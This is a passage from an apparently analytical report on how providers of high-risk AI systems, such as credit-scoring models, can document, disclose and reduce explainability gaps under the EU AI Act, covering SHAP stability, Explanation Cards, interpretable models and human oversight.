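The explanation also assigns 0 to the car loan. Removing either loan would have changed the applicant's score from 1 to 0, so both influence the output and the explanation misses both. The stability rating of 4 out of 5 also looks high, given how often repeated runs disagreed in the tests by Hwang and colleagues.

The impossibility results of Günther and colleagues limit what a reader can infer from an explanation about other cases, so they don't directly contradict a high faithfulness score. They still matter here because the Annex IV documentation is supposed to inform authorities about the whole system.

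Sovrano and colleagues say their ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods they examined, and they give SHAP top marks only for exact values. As a relative comparison, the ranking can help a provider decide which method to test first. The 0.87 figure doesn't belong in the file as evidence of compliance, because it describes SHAP in general. The provider in the worked entry used the best-scoring method and still got 140 changes in 1,000.

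The researchers also suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and compressing the results into short trees or rules for the documentation. This would make the file easier to read, but compression can introduce errors, so the provider would need to record how often the short version's output differs from the model's.

### Measuring "explainability debt"

In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes tracking gaps across all of a system's decisions over time. The central measure, the Explainability Debt Score, is the share of decisions that no available method explains well enough. Pathak calculated the score weekly for a year from samples of 500 decisions by a financial firm's fraud detection system, and reports that it rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the system's accuracy stayed at 98.46%.

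Whether a decision counts as explained "well enough" depends on a score with three parts. Half of the score is based on how much of the prediction the top eight features account for, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME rank features similarly, and 20% on whether explanations of similar decisions stay consistent from week to week. None of these directly tests faithfulness, and the first can penalise a clear model. For example, a scorecard that adds up points spread evenly over 30 questions is easy to follow, but its top eight questions account for only 27% of the total.

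The reported results are inconsistent. Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week, but a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week. At 0.008 a week, the score would have ended the year at 0.52. The same problem affects the main claim, that the measure predicted an audit failure six months ahead. The score was 0.17 in week 26, so at 0.008 a week it would have crossed the firm's limit of 0.25 in week 36, not in week 50 as forecast. The score never crossed the limit. It was 0.23 in week 52, when the auditors arrived, and their arrival was the reported "breach".

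Transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume but 78% of the debt, or 0.18 of the 0.23. This is impossible if the score is a share of all decisions, because 12% of decisions can contribute at most 0.12, even if none of them has an adequate explanation. The weekly samples deliberately overrepresented large transactions, and perhaps Pathak didn't correct for this. In that case, the overall figure of 23% isn't the share of all decisions.

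Pathak presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13 and maps its tools to the Act, but several of the citations are wrong:

| Citation | What Pathak cites it for | What it covers in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Overriding outputs | Checks by two people on remote biometric identification. Overriding is in Article 14(4)(d). |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Monitoring after sale | Data management. Monitoring is in Article 17(1)(h). |
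| Article 26(5) | Keeping logs | Monitoring by deployers. Logs are in Article 26(6). |
| Recital 47 | Contesting individual decisions | The safety of products such as robots. Recital 171 covers explanations of decisions. |

Recital 47 of the 2021 proposal did deal with opaque systems, which may explain that mistake. Pathak also writes that Article 13 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, although the amendment had already postponed it. He or she further describes the article as entitling affected individuals to an explanation on demand, which is closer to Article 86. The case study doesn't fit the argument well, because point 5(b) of Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A provider that copied this mapping into its technical documentation would cite the wrong duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of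 the Act, is a safer starting point.

The idea behind TRACE is still useful. After a model goes live, its explanations can deteriorate even while its accuracy, which providers routinely monitor, holds steady. An average can also hide a problem in the cases that matter most. The provider of the credit-scoring model could check for both problems without the composite score by repeating its own test every quarter and reporting the number of changed explanations separately for groups such as young applicants or people who have recently moved to the country. If 140 changes in 1,000 were split into 50 in one group of 500 and 90 in the other, the provider would know where to look for the cause and which applicants most need the safeguard.

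## Telling deployers what an explanation does not show

The technical documentation is for authorities and assessors, so a bank's credit officers may never learn from it that SHAP's main reason for a refusal changed in 140 of 1,000 repeat runs. They depend on the instructions for use. Under Article 13(2), the information in these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and it must also matter to deployers and be something they can find and understand. A provider has to condense a long specialist file into a short text for bank staff that still covers what the explanations can't do.

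### From the file to the instructions

According to Schnurr, the technical documentation includes some of the contents that Article 13(3) requires in the instructions for use. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists the instructions among the items that Annex IV requires in the technical documentation. An assessor will therefore have both, and can notice if the technical documentation records 140 changes while the provider uses the instructions to promise a clear reason for every decision.

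Instructions are hard to make both complete and concise. If the provider copies its whole file entry into them, the officer has to search for one useful sentence among sampling settings and confidence intervals. Shortening the entry to "explanations may vary" leaves a sentence that is correct but useless. The Act doesn't specify how much detail to give. Schnurr finds it informative that providers have to share only selected information with deployers, and adds that summaries are easier to understand and can protect trade secrets. But summaries must keep enough detail for a deployer to learn something meaningful. Under Recital 72, providers should also consider what their target deployers need and are likely to know, and include examples of limitations where appropriate.

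The most workable reading is that the instructions must be complete for the deployer's tasks. A provider can then leave out a detail if no deployer would act differently on learning it. The size of SHAP's comparison sample is such a detail for most banks. The provider would still have to include the share of refusals that will need a full review by hand, because the bank has to employ people to do them.

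### Readers fill in what is missing

A provider can't rely on readers to notice when an explanation doesn't answer their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could tell from a SHAP chart which features had mattered most. Four also used the chart to infer how the score would change if a feature changed, which SHAP values don't show. One reasoned that because three features had negative contributions, their values must be too low and the applicant should increase them.

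Adding more charts didn't reliably help. The interviewers showed people three kinds of explanation side by side. Together these answered every question, but people tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive. Some misread one chart and then thought another chart confirmed their reading because it seemed to match.

In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, about half saw SHAP charts. They answered ten questions. The chart didn't contain the answers to six of them, so the right response to those six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

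| What people had seen beforehand | All questions | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart and a short note on what it shows | 49.3% correct | 67.6% | about 37% |
| The chart and a chatbot that explained its limits when a question went beyond them | 61.5% | 79.2% | about 50% |
| The same, but the chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer the question | 76.0% | 80.4% | about 73% |

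(The last column follows from the other two, since four of the ten questions were answerable.)

People took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something about the charts. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions first and spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, so practice may account for part of the gain. Credit officers, who see these charts every day, might do better than the public.

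The first row matters most for providers. A note that describes only what a chart shows leaves most readers unaware of what the chart doesn't show. Xuan and colleagues also advise against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. They didn't test such a list, but the advice fits Article 13(2) well. The instructions should focus on the wrong conclusions deployers are likely to draw.

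### Model cards and saliency cards

Short standard documents for AI models go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany each trained model. A model card covers the model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, and caveats. It also lists uses for which the model is unsuitable, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. Schnurr suggests basing the instructions for use on model cards, but notes that the cards usually contain little information about risks or the larger system around the model.

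*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to explanation methods that score the importance of each input feature. Each card describes a method by ten attributes, such as whether it gives the same result every time and how much the result depends on its settings. For example, one common method compares an image with a blank one, which is usually black. Black pixels on an X-ray can indicate a fracture, so with that setting the method would treat the fracture as unimportant. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine users and found that they had been choosing methods by popularity or familiarity, and that the cards helped them choose according to the task.

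A hospital can learn from a saliency card that a method is sensitive to its settings, but a doctor can't use the card to tell whether the explanation of one patient's result is sound. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposed Explanation Cards in June 2026 and revised the proposal in October. Each card accompanies a single explanation and adds information about how far it holds, with plain instructions for reading it. This makes the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for working out which conclusions are valid.

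### A card for a refused loan

The paper's first example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and gives her the counterfactual explanation that she would have got it with $14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan relies on assumptions that the explanation doesn't support.

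Let f be the model's score and t the score needed for approval. The applicant's data is x and the counterfactual is x′. The paper identifies three assumptions:

- **Monotonicity.** More is never worse, so $15,000 would also be enough. Formally, raising feature j above its value in x′ by any amount λ ≥ 0 keeps the score at t or higher.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** The advice still works if other details change along the way, such as her age and income. Formally, each feature has a range around its value in x′, and f(z) ≥ t for every person z whose features all lie within those ranges.
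- **Stability around the input.** Similar applicants would get the same advice. Formally, each feature has a range around its value in x, and for everyone within those ranges f(z) < t ≤ f(z + (x′ − x)). The bank refuses them all, and the same change would get them all approved.

The paper proves that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, so it adds nothing to the information in the score. Either kind of stability makes it informative. Monotonicity in one feature isn't enough, because it settles the decision only along a single line through the space of possible applicants. If features are continuous, a random sample of people will practically never include anyone exactly on that line, whereas some people do fall inside the box formed by a set of ranges.

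The paper proves these theorems for continuous models, and they bear on what the provider tells the reader. A continuous score can't jump, so almost any counterfactual that clears the threshold has a box of values around it in which every applicant passes. But the box might be only a few cents wide, and an applicant who doesn't know its size can't rely on it. The card therefore has to state the range of each value in the box.

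The paper's sample card uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, an old dataset with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 DM. The advice remains valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. According to the card, the model also refuses similar applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, and they would get the same advice.

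Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving. Knowing the condition also helps the bank, whose staff might otherwise recommend a checking account to the same customer.

This card is easy to produce for a single decision tree. Each leaf of the tree is a box in which everyone gets the same score, so the provider can read the ranges off the leaf that contains the counterfactual. The 800-tree credit model has no such leaf, but its provider could find the leaf that contains the counterfactual in each tree and keep only the region where all 800 leaves overlap. The score is constant there, but the overlap of so many leaves may be extremely small. Finding the largest region in which the score only has to stay above the threshold is much harder, and the paper doesn't demonstrate it for a large model.

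The card also describes only the current model. If an applicant follows its advice for two years and then reapplies, the bank may be using a retrained model with different boxes. A bank that uses such cards should therefore put a model version and an expiry date on them.

### A card for a heart-disease prediction

The second card is for a doctor who reads SHAP values from a heart-disease model. It checks two assumptions: that similar patients have similar SHAP values, and that predicted risk rises with age wherever the SHAP values for age rise.

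The provider first finds the 50 patients most similar to this one, measuring the distance between two patients as the largest difference in any single feature. The ranges of these 50 patients' features define a region. In the paper's example, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325 mg/dl, among other limits. This is a broad definition of "similar", but the card prints the ranges so that the doctor can see them.

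The card then plots the neighbours' SHAP values for age as dots, with a curve through them. Widely scattered dots at the same age mean that the patient's own value isn't typical of similar patients.

Even tightly grouped dots can mislead, because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. To check for this, the provider takes each neighbour in turn, varies the age in the data, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. This gives a line for each neighbour i:

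line at age a = f(neighbour i at age a) − f(neighbour i) + SHAP value of neighbour i's age

The last two terms shift the line so that it passes through the neighbour's dot. The highest and lowest of these lines at each age form an envelope around the curve.

Suppose one neighbour is a 43-year-old patient with a SHAP value of −0.2 for age, and another is 53 with a value of 0, so the dots rise by 0.2. The provider changes the first patient's age to 53 and runs the model again. If the score rises by 0.2, the first patient's line reaches 0 at age 53 and meets the second dot, so the chart correctly showed how the prediction would change. If the score falls by 0.3 instead, the line ends at −0.5, and the envelope at age 53 stretches from −0.5 to 0. The prediction for this patient fell with age, although the dots rose. A wide envelope is therefore a warning to the doctor not to use the chart to judge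 how the prediction would change.

In the paper, both situations occurred in one model, which combined 100 trees of depth three. The envelope was narrow for one patient and wide for another. General instructions therefore can't establish whether the model's SHAP charts are reliable and can only explain to the doctor how to check each one.

The envelope covers only the patients whose lines the provider calculated, so another patient in the same region could fall outside it. The paper also doesn't specify how wide an envelope is too wide. A provider would have to choose a cut-off and justify it, since a busy doctor shouldn't have to judge the width by eye.

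SHAP values can also become informative if the provider states a tolerance for each one, meaning how much it can vary within the region. The values add up to the score minus a fixed average, so the score can't vary by more than the sum of the tolerances. If scores run from 0 to 1, the theorem requires this sum to be smaller than either the patient's score or 1 minus that score. For a patient who scores 0.7, tolerances that add up to 0.25 guarantee that everyone in the region scores between 0.45 and 0.95. With 20 features, even a tolerance of 0.05 for each adds up to 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

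### Do the cards satisfy Article 13?

The paper argues that Explanation Cards could help providers meet Article 13 because they explain individual outputs clearly and show where the explanations stop being valid. This helps deployers judge the system's capabilities and limitations, which the instructions for use must cover. The paper also suggests that a bank could draw on a card when preparing the explanation it owes an applicant under Article 86.

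This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a provider with cards complies. Article 13(3)(b), in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns the limitations of the *system*. A flaw in an explanation most clearly counts as one when the explanation is part of the product, as in the credit-scoring software. The software generates a new card for every decision, so the cards can't replace the instructions for use, which accompany the system as a whole and still have to explain how to read the cards. The cards fit better under Article 13(3)(d), as a technical measure that helps deployers interpret outputs.

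The cards also cover only tabular data, so a company that ranks CVs with a language model can't use them. Even for tabular data, each explanation method and each use needs its own card, designed around what its readers know and want to find out. The paper offers two designs and describes the one for SHAP as more technical.

No one had tested the cards on users when the paper appeared. The paper leaves to future work which conclusions people draw and whether the cards prevent the wrong ones. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues supports the general idea, but it tested a chatbot that responded to each person's questions, which a printed card can't do.

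### A disclosure for the credit-scoring system

The provider of the 800-tree model doesn't need a full Explanation Card to apply the same principle. Its software displays a main reason only if five SHAP runs agree, and the instructions could describe this feature as follows:

> **Main reason for a low score (model version 2.4)**
>
> The main reason is the item that lowered this applicant's score the most, compared with a sample of past applicants. When the screen shows a main reason, five calculations with different samples gave the same result, but a sixth might not. The main reason does not show that changing the item would raise the score. If it is a recent change of address, for example, you should not tell the applicant to reapply after a year at the same address. It also does not show that the item counts in the same way for other applicants, or that items not displayed had no effect.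 If the screen shows no main reason, which we expect for about a quarter of refusals or more, you should review the application in full without relying on the score. You should also set the main reason aside if it relies on data that the applicant disputes, or if the screen shows a different model version. In our test of 1,000 refusals, a single repeat calculation changed the main reason in 14% of cases. The test did not measure whether the reasons were right.

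The sentence about a sixth calculation is included because five runs can agree by chance. About 280 in 1,000 refusals have no settled main reason, and about 18 of those 280 would still pass the five-run check.

The provider may not want to print the last two sentences, since they could put off buyers. Without them, a bank would probably take five matching runs as proof that the reason is correct. The technical documentation includes the name of the person responsible, the failed counterfactual search and the threshold for a new review, but the draft omits them because a credit officer couldn't use them.

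Even this text is too long to read with every refusal. Article 13(2) allows instructions "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise", so the software could display one line beside the main reason, such as "Changing this item may not raise the score", with a link to the full text. The officer would then see a warning about the most likely mistake while reading the reason.

The provider can test the wording before it sells the system. It could show 20 credit officers several refusals with their main reasons and ask them questions they can't answer from the display, with "cannot tell" as one of the options. If most officers still say that a longer stay at the same address would raise the score, the wording isn't clear enough, even if it is accurate.

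The provider also needs to update the disclosure when the model changes. Schnurr recommends that the instructions for each new release list what has changed since the last major version, including changes in known risks and limitations. If the main reason changed in 20% of repeat runs with version 2.5, instead of 14%, the bank would need to know before installing it, because more refusals would probably need a full review.

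## Reducing the risk: simpler models, safeguards and human oversight

A disclosure can stop a credit officer from trusting a bad explanation, but it doesn't change the score. If the model underrates people who have recently moved to the country, it will still underrate them after the officer reads the warning, and the officer still can't tell which refusals are wrong. The Act therefore puts information last among the measures a provider must take.

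### The order of measures in Article 9(5)

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the high-risk system's whole life. Under Article 9(5), which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the consolidated text, a provider choosing its measures must:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible"
2. where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks that it can't eliminate
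3. give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train them

The second step covers only risks that "cannot be eliminated", so a provider that knows how to eliminate a risk through design can't use a safeguard or a warning instead.

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that design or technical information can reasonably mitigate, and a risk can meet that test even when nobody can explain the part of the system that causes it. Perhaps no method can explain the network that condenses account transactions, but the danger is that the bank wrongly refuses people and nobody notices. A different model, or a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person, can reduce that danger. A provider who argued that Article 9 doesn't apply because nobody can supply the missing explanation would be confusing that explanation with the risk.

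The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk, which must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. In practice, the provider makes that judgement first. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels.

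One hazard with the 800-tree credit model is that the screen could show a main reason that isn't settled. The five-run check misses this in about 18 of 1,000 refusals, which would be too many if the provider's limit were 10 in 1,000. A sixth run would halve the number to about 9, but it would require more computing time and about nine more full reviews per 1,000 refusals.

A provider that already knew its result was 18 could set its limit at 20 and pass. Article 9(8) makes this harder by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A limit set in advance can still be too generous, so an assessor has to check the reasons for the limit as well as the result.

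### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The most radical design measure is to replace the opaque model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

One problem with explaining a black-box model is that the explanation can't be completely faithful to it. An explanation that reproduced everything the model does would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the person reading it usually doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%.

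Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data, which is much harder with a model that nobody can read.

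Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as this list of rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
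3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is short enough for anyone to see that it treats young men differently and object to that, though being short doesn't make it fair. It also leaves less room for clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a file with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

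An algorithm found these rules by minimising the following quantity:

share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to remove one rule. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong in 34% of cases scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of six rules that is wrong in 32% of cases scores 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list. A provider that trains a model this way can report λ in the technical documentation as a measure of its trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

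Rudin notes, however, that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short list can match a secret product, but not that it can match the best complex model. To show that simple models can do this, Rudin relies on other research in which standard and interpretable machine learning tools predicted rearrest about equally well.

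Two years earlier, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), by the inventors of the explanation method LIME, had argued the opposite. It accepted that interpretable models are as accurate as others in some applications, but called a restriction to them "often a severe limitation". It favoured letting developers choose any model and explain it afterwards. The weaknesses of post-hoc explanations have since made that option less attractive, but they do not affect whether restricting developers to interpretable models reduces accuracy.

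### How much accuracy interpretable models cost

The answer depends heavily on which interpretable model one tests. Logistic regression and short decision trees are the traditional choices. A newer one is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + … + f₂₀(years at address)

An EBM can also include a few terms that combine two features. If a feature appears in only one curve, a credit officer can read off exactly how changing that feature would change the score for any applicant. A SHAP chart of the 800-tree model can't show this. An EBM is harder to take in than the scorecard with three rules because it has 20 curves, but each curve is part of the model's actual calculation.

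Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 models on 51 real datasets, including the German credit data and Give Me Some Credit. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. The expected share of datasets on which model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1236 |
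| XGBoost, default settings | 1229 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 882 |

XGBoost builds hundreds of decision trees in sequence, much like the model in the credit example. The EBM would beat logistic regression on about 88% of datasets, and it is level with XGBoost at default settings. The comparison with XGBoost favours the EBM, because only the EBM was tuned. After tuning, XGBoost ranked above every version of the EBM.

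An Elo rating also counts wins and ignores their size. A model that always lost by a tenth of a percentage point would have a terrible rating, even though no applicant would notice the difference. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every class equally. Logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on one dataset, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. The simplest model can therefore perform almost as well as a more complex one or far worse, and a provider has to test them on its own data to find out which.

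The paper's own model, a neural network with a built-in sparse autoencoder, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and was 0.064 behind on the other. The paper classes the model as fully interpretable, but that depends on whether the descriptions of the autoencoder's components are right, which a bank would have to check.

Other results favour the EBM more clearly. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked it ahead of XGBoost on average across regression datasets, although some black-box models did better than the EBM. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) studied newer models of the same additive family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

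Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) consistently ranked at the top. When it was to sort cases into two classes, such as whether or not a borrower will default, no stable ranking emerged, and a dataset's properties didn't predict which method would perform best. A provider that tried one interpretable model, found it inadequate and went back to its 800 trees should therefore have tried several, because one model's failure is weak evidence that the others would fail too.

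Rudin's claim holds reasonably well for credit data, where the study of credit-risk models found even logistic regression only moderately behind. It is too strong for tabular data in general, because tuned tree models and neural networks still lead the general rankings. None of these benchmarks covers free text such as CVs, which no short rule list can interpret.

### Does Article 9(5) require the simpler model?

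Rudin proposed two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are. The Act states neither rule explicitly, but Article 9(5) is closer to the stricter one than its wording suggests.

Suppose an EBM predicts defaults as well as the 800 trees do. Replacing the trees is then technically feasible, and it removes the risk that an unstable explanation hides a wrongful refusal. Article 9(5)(a) doesn't mention cost, so the provider can't easily object that its engineers would need another three months. Even if the trees were slightly more accurate, that wouldn't help the provider's case, because Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not necessarily the highest available.

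The provider's best answer is that Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which can come from inaccuracy as well as opacity. If the bank refuses 2,000 applicants a year using the trees, at least 28% of them, or 560 people, get a refusal with no settled main reason. Most people would probably still prefer the EBM if it wrongly refused 20 more applicants who would have repaid their loans, but not if it wrongly refused 400 more. Article 9(4) requires an "appropriate balance" between measures but doesn't specify how to weigh a wrongful refusal against an unexplained one.

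The final text is also slightly less demanding than the 2021 proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". It instead requires them to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to an acceptable residual level, so they don't have to use every conceivable means.

Article 9(5) can therefore oblige a provider to choose an interpretable model if the explainability gap creates a real risk to applicants, an interpretable model performs about as well for the intended purpose, and no other measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level, though no court has ruled on this. It doesn't require interpretable models in general. Rudin's milder proposal is nearly law already, because Annex IV requires the provider to document its trade-offs, which it can hardly do without testing an alternative.

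The provider could also change parts of the model instead of replacing all of it. Rudin describes a spectrum that includes models with light constraints, such as a rule that the output may only rise as a certain feature rises. The provider could train its 800 trees so that an extra missed payment never improves a score. The trees would be no easier to follow, but the credit officer would have one fact to rely on for every applicant. The provider could also drop the network that condenses transactions, feed the model ten named features instead, such as the number of months with an overdraft, and measure any loss of accuracy.

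A recruitment company could use a language model to extract specific facts from CVs, such as years of experience or a driving licence, and then rank the applicants on those facts with a scorecard. This would lose whatever the language model can judge from the text as a whole, and the extraction could be biased, but a recruiter could find mistakes by checking each fact against the CV.

### Safeguards that work without an explanation

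If part of a system remains opaque, the provider can still limit the damage by controlling that part's inputs and outputs and when the system is allowed to decide.

**Testing by subgroup** shows which groups the model gets wrong more often, even if nobody can explain why. The sample from each group has to be large enough. If the model is wrong about 12% of applicants in a group of 1,000, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. In a group of 50 it is about 9 points, and the test could miss a serious problem. In credit scoring, a bank also doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. Tests on past borrowers therefore reveal little about wrongful refusals, unless the bank has approved some applicants against the model's recommendation or can obtain refused applicants' later repayment records elsewhere.

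**Limits on use** follow from those results. If the scores are unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, the provider can exclude these people from the intended purpose, and the bank has to assess them in another way. This is a safeguard only if the bank is able to do so. A bank without the staff might turn these customers away, which would be worse than an unreliable score.

**Confidence thresholds** let a system abstain, which means that it passes a case to a person instead of producing an output. Suppose a model makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 test cases. In 900 of the cases it is confident and makes 27 mistakes, and in the other 100 it is unsure and makes 33. If the system abstains on those 100, its own error rate falls from 6% to 3%. What happens to applicants depends on the credit officers:

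| Mistakes by officers on the 100 referred cases | Total mistakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 52 |
| 33 | 60 |
| 40 | 67 |

If officers get 40 of these cases wrong, abstention makes things worse, even though the system's published error rate has halved. The provider should therefore test the officers and the system together, and count how many applicants from each group are referred. If recent arrivals make up 200 of the 1,000 applicants but 60 of the 100 referrals, 30% of them wait for a review, compared with 5% of everyone else.

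Models can also be confidently wrong, especially about someone who resembles nobody in the training data. A confidence threshold won't catch such a case, but a separate check can, for instance by referring any applicant whose income is outside the range in the training data. The five-run check in the credit example is a third kind of check, which responds to an unstable explanation rather than an uncertain score. An applicant can trigger any one of these checks without triggering the others.

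**Monitoring** has to catch problems that testing missed. Defaults take a year or more to appear, so a bank needs earlier signs, such as a change in the average score for one group or a jump in complaints. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, which supplies the data. The bank also needs a plan for when the signs are bad and nobody can explain them. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust. For credit scoring, the obvious backup is the old scorecard, if the bank has kept it up to date.

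The extent of these measures should depend on the stakes. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* develops a framework for scaling transparency, oversight and other controls to the risk. Under this framework, a provider would need stronger safeguards for a mortgage than for a small overdraft, even if it used the same model for both.

### Who oversees the system, and with what powers

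Article 14(2) gives human oversight a special role where risks persist despite the other requirements, as they usually do when part of a system cannot be explained. Under Article 14(3), the provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

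Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists assigning competent human oversight among a deployer's main duties. Article 26(2) requires the people assigned to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that they have authority only if overriding the system does not hurt their careers, as it could if their employer measures staff by how many cases they process. It also recommends training them with cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

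Staff also need time for reviews. If a quarter of 2,000 refusals a year require a full review, and each review takes 40 minutes, the bank needs about 333 hours of a credit officer's time a year.

An overseer can sometimes check part of a system without understanding the whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a system that assesses recorded job interviews. One module transcribes the applicant's answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, turns them into a fit score from 0 to 100%. Even if nobody can explain why an applicant got 62%, a recruiter can compare the transcript with the video, and might find that the software mistranscribed the answers of someone with a strong accent. The recruiter can't make this check if the provider shows only the final score.

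A European standard on oversight is in preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It is still a draft without legal effect. Its published contents list sets out the subjects of the clauses, several of which correspond to gaps in the Act:

| Heading in the draft | Related text in the Act |
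|---|---|
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention (5.2.4) | Article 14(3)(a) requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible" |
| Limitations on residual risk (5.4.2) | Article 9(5) requires an acceptable residual risk but no particular level |
| Testing for automation bias (5.5.2) | Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness of it |
| Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools (5.6) | Article 14(4)(c) refers to the tools available |
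| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition (5.7) | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) name these powers briefly |

The draft lists the clause on residual risk under measures that the deployer carries out. This suggests that the draft deals with how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's staff. That matters a great deal for explainability gaps, because "a credit officer will check it" is the easiest safeguard for a provider to write down. A separate clause on overload and conflict (5.2.5) covers a closely related problem.

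The draft also has clauses on three categories of oversight: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. A bank could combine them, for example by having officers review every refusal in which the five SHAP runs disagree and a second team check a random sample of all decisions each month. Nobody could intervene in a lift's emergency stop within a tenth of a second, so oversight there has to rely on testing beforehand and review afterwards.

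### When a reviewer makes things worse

Adding a person doesn't automatically reduce errors. A reviewer improves accuracy only if the mistakes they catch outnumber the correct outputs they overturn:

(error rate) × (share of errors caught) > (1 − error rate) × (share of correct outputs overturned)

If a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a credit officer who catches 60 of those errors and wrongly overturns 4% of the 900 correct outputs reduces the total to 76 mistakes (40 missed and 36 introduced). If a better model makes only 50 mistakes, the same officer, working at the same rates, catches 30 and overturns 38 correct outputs. That leaves 58 mistakes, eight more than without the officer. Oversight by the same people can therefore begin to add mistakes overall as models improve.

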